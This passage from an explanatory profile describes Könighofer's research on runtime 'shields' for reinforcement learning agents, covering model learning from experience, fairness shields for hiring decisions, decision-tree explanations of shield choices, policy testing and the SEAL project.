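| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the agents trained with a shield did better than the unshielded agent during training but worse once the shield was removed, so here too the shield has to stay in place after training. An agent that never crashes has little opportunity to learn what causes crashes, and the penalties only partly made up for this. With the shield in place, the four agents performed almost equally well.

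### Learning the model from experience

Online shielding still requires a description of how the environment behaves. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, removed this requirement by learning the MDP from the agent's own experience. Könighofer, Bloem, Edi Muškardin and Kim Larsen of Aalborg University in Denmark were the other authors. Their method repeats three steps:

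1. The agent explores for 1,000 episodes, and the software records its actions and the safety-relevant things it observes.
2. A learning algorithm turns the records into an MDP. It arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, merges points whose later behaviour is statistically similar, and estimates the probabilities from how often each outcome occurred.
3. TEMPEST computes a shield from this MDP, and the agent continues exploring with the new shield.

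In the first round there is no model, so the shield allows everything. In later rounds, the software treats any action it has never observed as harmless, because the agent could not explore otherwise. For the final shield, the researchers recommend treating such actions as harmful, so that the agent avoids anything it has not tried.

Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 simulated grids with slippery floors and pits, using three layouts, each in eight sizes. They ran each experiment 30 times. The agent had to reach a goal without falling into a pit. The shield checked only two steps ahead, and its model included only the type of floor and whether there was a pit next to the agent.

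The benefit of the shield depended on the layout. In one layout, the direct route ran over slippery tiles beside the pits. The shield made no difference in the three smallest grids with this layout. In the fourth, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal reliably even after 30,000 episodes.

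A layout with walls gave similar results. In its largest grid, the shielded agents had all learned a reliable route after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still had not after 30,000. In the third layout, where the pits were further from the best routes, the shield had hardly any effect at any grid size.

In the grids with walls, the method helped when the learned model was smaller than the environment. This is promising for larger tasks, where only a few features may matter for safety. But the researchers tested it only with simple agents that store their estimates in a table, and left combining it with deep learning to future work.

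Learning the model also means giving up absolute safety, because the agent has to fall into some pits before the software can learn where the danger is. This is acceptable in a simulation, but with a real robot near people it would defeat the shield's purpose. An earlier method by Pranger, Könighofer, Tappler and others needs less trial and error because engineers supply the MDP's structure and the software updates only the probabilities. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites Könighofer's papers from 2018 and 2020.

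### The limits that remain

A shield's guarantees apply to the model and extend to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If a dangerous state counts as harmless in the model, the shield will let the agent enter it.

A shield also cannot correct faulty perception. It can keep a robot out of any state labelled as a collision in its model, but it cannot ensure that the robot's camera detects a person. The standard method assumes that the shield receives the exact state of the environment. Researchers have developed shields for agents that observe only part of that state, but these are much harder to compute and may have to block some safe actions as a precaution.

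The third limit is size, because a shield takes longer to compute as the number of states grows, and that number can multiply with each added robot, vehicle or safety-relevant feature. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may require far more.

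## What does she say about trustworthy AI, and what is her group working on?

Könighofer wants people to be able to trust AI systems that act on their own. Her known public statements are about such systems, including vehicles, drones and robots.

She works on safety, not security. Baustädter notes that the German word "Sicherheit" covers both. It is a safety failure if a parcel robot hits someone because it learned a bad route, and a security failure if it does so because an intruder took control of it.

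Könighofer made the same distinction in her 2024 slides. She listed eight themes for TU Graz, with a reference to the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and her own group covered all of them except privacy, security and sustainability. The distinction is not strict, because TU Graz's *Team Könighofer* includes "secure" among the qualities the group wants AI systems to have.

### Combining rules with learning

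Könighofer wants to combine symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and logic, with sub-symbolic AI, which learns from data and includes neural networks. The reason, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is that neural networks perform better than other methods on problems that people understand poorly, but they lack the guarantees that symbolic methods provide. In a shielded system, the shield is the symbolic part.

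She wants formal methods to improve a system's performance as well as its safety. For example, her group creates extra training data with fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs. On her ISEC staff page, she writes that she wants engineers to be able to use shields to certify systems such as medical devices and self-driving cars in cities.

In June 2026, she told TU Graz that her group examines selected aspects of a neural network's decisions rather than trying to understand them as a whole, "because that is an extraordinarily difficult challenge". The group uses symbolic AI to enforce defined rules before an action takes effect. Her example was an autonomous vehicle about to drive off an embankment.

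To prevent this accident, the shield needs only a few facts, such as the vehicle's position, speed and proposed action, even though the network may have millions of parameters. However, the network remains unexplained, and behaviour that no rule covers goes unchecked.

### Who writes the rules?

A shield can enforce a rule only if someone has stated it precisely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the problem must be "well understood and articulated". This is easy for the embankment, because an engineer can mark the edge of the road on a map and forbid the vehicle to cross it. "Drive considerately" is harder to turn into a precise rule, and one such as "stay 20 metres behind other vehicles" captures only part of it.

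In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a program does some of the preparation by generating the model of a simulated grid world, which the user does not have to write or even read. The user still has to supply the safety rule and decide how much risk to accept.

People mostly agree on the rule for collisions, but a company, a regulator and the people affected might each write different ethical and legal norms. A shield would enforce any of them equally strictly. Könighofer's research on fairness shows how much the choice of norm matters.

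### Fairness shields

In her talk *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer (2023) presented shields for goals other than safety, which balance an improvement in performance or fairness against the downside of interfering. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote with four others, applies shielding to automated decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025.

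Most methods for reducing bias change the training data or the training process. Many guarantee fairness only on average, so a particular series of 100 decisions can still be biased. A fairness shield guarantees that every series meets a fairness limit by the end.

In the paper's running example, a company is hiring a customer service team in a country with two official languages. Candidates apply one at a time, and a machine learning model recommends accepting or rejecting each one. The shield receives the candidate's language group, the recommendation and the cost of overriding it, and makes the final decision.

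Even in this simple case, fairness has more than one meaning. The company could require roughly equal numbers of speakers of each language on the team, or similar acceptance rates for both groups. If 80 speakers of language A and 20 of language B apply, and the company accepts half of each group, the acceptance rates are equal but the team has 40 speakers of A and 10 of B. The shield can enforce either rule, but the company has to choose one.

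Cano and colleagues tested two standard definitions:

- **Demographic parity.** The acceptance rates of the two groups must differ by no more than a limit κ.
- **Equal opportunity.** The same limit applies, but only qualified people count.

Equal opportunity is precise but can be hard to measure, because someone has to find out afterwards who was qualified. A bank, for example, rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

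#### How the shield decides

The software works backward from the last decision. Let v be the lowest expected cost of all the overrides still to come. After the last decision, v = 0 if the series meets the fairness limit and v = ∞ if it does not. Before each earlier decision,

v = Σ θ(x) · min{v(follow), v(override) + c},

where the sum runs over every possible next candidate x, θ(x) is the probability of that candidate, and c is the cost of overriding the recommendation. The terms v(follow) and v(override) are the values of v after the shield follows or overrides it. The infinite cost rules out any choice that would make a violation unavoidable.

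Suppose κ = 0.1 and nine of ten candidates have received a decision. The company has accepted three of five from group A and two of four from group B. The tenth candidate belongs to group B, and the model recommends rejection. Rejecting this person would leave acceptance rates of 3/5 and 2/5, a difference of 0.2, which exceeds κ. Accepting them would make both rates 3/5, so the shield overrides the model.

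The shield accepts this person because of their language group rather than their qualifications. The method does not determine whether an employer may legally do this.

The number of possible series grows exponentially with their length, but demographic parity depends on only four counts: how many people from each group applied and how many of them the company accepted. The software therefore treats all series with the same counts as one, which keeps the computation manageable. If the estimated probabilities are wrong, the fairness guarantee still holds, but the shield may intervene at a higher cost than necessary.

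#### Results

Cano and colleagues used four public datasets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. The sensitive attributes were race, gender and age. They trained models in five ways, four of them designed to reduce bias. They simulated series of 100 decisions for demographic parity and series of 75 for equal opportunity.

Without a shield, the models broke the fairness limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but they never broke it with a shield. Computing a shield took about a second.

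Accuracy fell because the shield overrode some correct recommendations. At κ = 0.1, the average accuracy loss stayed below 9% for demographic parity with every dataset and training method. But for equal opportunity on the German credit data, it exceeded 50% with every training method. A fairness guarantee therefore does not ensure good decisions. For example, a company that rejected everyone would satisfy both definitions, since each group's acceptance rate would be zero.

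Regulators often check fairness at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and reusing the same shield for each period can fail. Suppose each period has 50 candidates. In the first, the company rejects everyone: one person from group A and 49 from group B. In the second, it accepts everyone: 49 from A and one from B. Each period is fair by itself, but overall the company has accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B.

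Dynamic shields avoid this problem by taking past decisions into account at the start of each period. In simulations of ten periods, they met the limit every time. But their formal guarantee holds only if there are enough candidates from both groups, and for equal opportunity, just about half of the simulations met that condition.

The method also assumes that the mix of candidates stays the same, but a bank's decisions this year may affect who applies next year. Cano and colleagues left this problem to future work.

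### Explaining a shield's decisions

A shield is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for each state but not the reasons for allowing them. In her 2023 talk, Könighofer said shields need to be explainable and proposed turning them into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. But a single tree for a whole shield can still be too large to understand.

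In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Pranger and Könighofer, split the explanation into three smaller trees. In their example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and the operator asks why it is not allowed to keep its speed.

1. **How risky is the situation?** The first tree classifies it as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The other categories are safe, dangerous (every action is too risky) and unsafe (a violation has already happened).
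2. **Which actions are allowed?** The second tree allows only braking, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
3. **What would happen otherwise?** The third tree shows that at its current speed the car would next be 2 metres from the obstacle, and would then hit it within two steps even if it braked.

When outcomes are random, the third tree shows the most likely accidents, adding more until their combined probability exceeds the risk limit. In a test on a simulated frozen lake with a 7.5% limit, the tree showed why the agent could not move north from one position by listing paths with a combined 8% chance of ending in a hole.

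Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated highway and on an aircraft that has to follow the centre line while taxiing. The table compares the size of each shield with the number of nodes (questions and answers) in the trees.

| Task | Entries in the shield | One tree for everything | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
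| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing aircraft, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree, which cuts 232,216 entries to 555 nodes in the largest task. Splitting the tree then helps a lot in both variable-speed tasks, but hardly at all in the fixed-speed ones.

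The trees stay small only if people supply useful concepts, such as the distance to the nearest hole or whether another car is alongside. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and did not test the explanations on users, so it is unknown how well people understand them.

An explanation also can't be more accurate than the shield's model. In the largest highway task, the shielded agent crashed a few times because the model did not match the simulator exactly. In such a case, the trees could correctly explain why the shield classified an action as safe even though the action led to a crash.

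The trees explain only the shield, so the operator learns why the car has to brake but not why the neural network would have kept the car at the same speed.

Könighofer told Baustädter that her group is now connecting the shield to a large language model so that users can easily get explanations of the shield's decisions. Rieder and colleagues also want to use generative AI to make the explanations understandable to non-specialists. Neither source gives results. A language model might produce a fluent explanation that does not match the shield's actual reason, but engineers could check it against the trees.

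### Testing and accountability

Her group also tests policies after training. With Martin Tappler and others, Könighofer developed a cycle of training a policy, searching for its failures and repairing them. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) used a model of the environment to find the states where a wrong decision would reduce safety most, and tested the policy there first. After each round of tests, the software calculated the best and worst results still possible, given the decisions it had seen. In a small grid with 196 states, it needed 33 of the policy's decisions to prove whether each state was safe. In drone policies designed to be safe, it found avoidable risks in 15 states under strong wind disturbance and 775 under the strongest. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each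 group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five but could miss some failures.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), which Könighofer co-wrote, looks for evidence of intent after an accident by measuring how close an agent's choices came to the best strategy for causing it. The aim is to help establish accountability. Her 2026 paper on molecular assembly combines reinforcement learning with constraint solving, in which software searches for solutions that satisfy a set of rules.

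### The SEAL project

SEAL, Könighofer's ASTRA project, combines her research on safety, fairness and explanation, and adds ethics. The FWF describes shields that block actions that are risky or violate norms, and that explain why a system acts as it does. It names mobility, robotics, logistics and healthcare as fields where AI systems increasingly act on their own.

The project's full title is uncertain. TU Graz calls it "Shielding for Explainable Correctness of Learned Systems", while ISEC calls it "Runtime Verification for Trustworthy AI". The FWF's announcement uses neither subtitle and describes the project under the heading "New foundations for a trustworthy AI".

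Explaining why a system acts as it does is more ambitious than explaining why a shield blocks an action. Given Könighofer's statement about neural networks, SEAL will probably explain behaviour in terms of the rules and the risks of each action rather than reconstruct the network's reasoning.

Ethical and legal rules will also be harder to write than collision rules because they often have exceptions and can conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to leave enough room for a cyclist. If a shield enforces both the line and the distance without exception, the car may have no permitted way to pass, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority. The announcements do not specify which norms SEAL will enforce or who will set these priorities.
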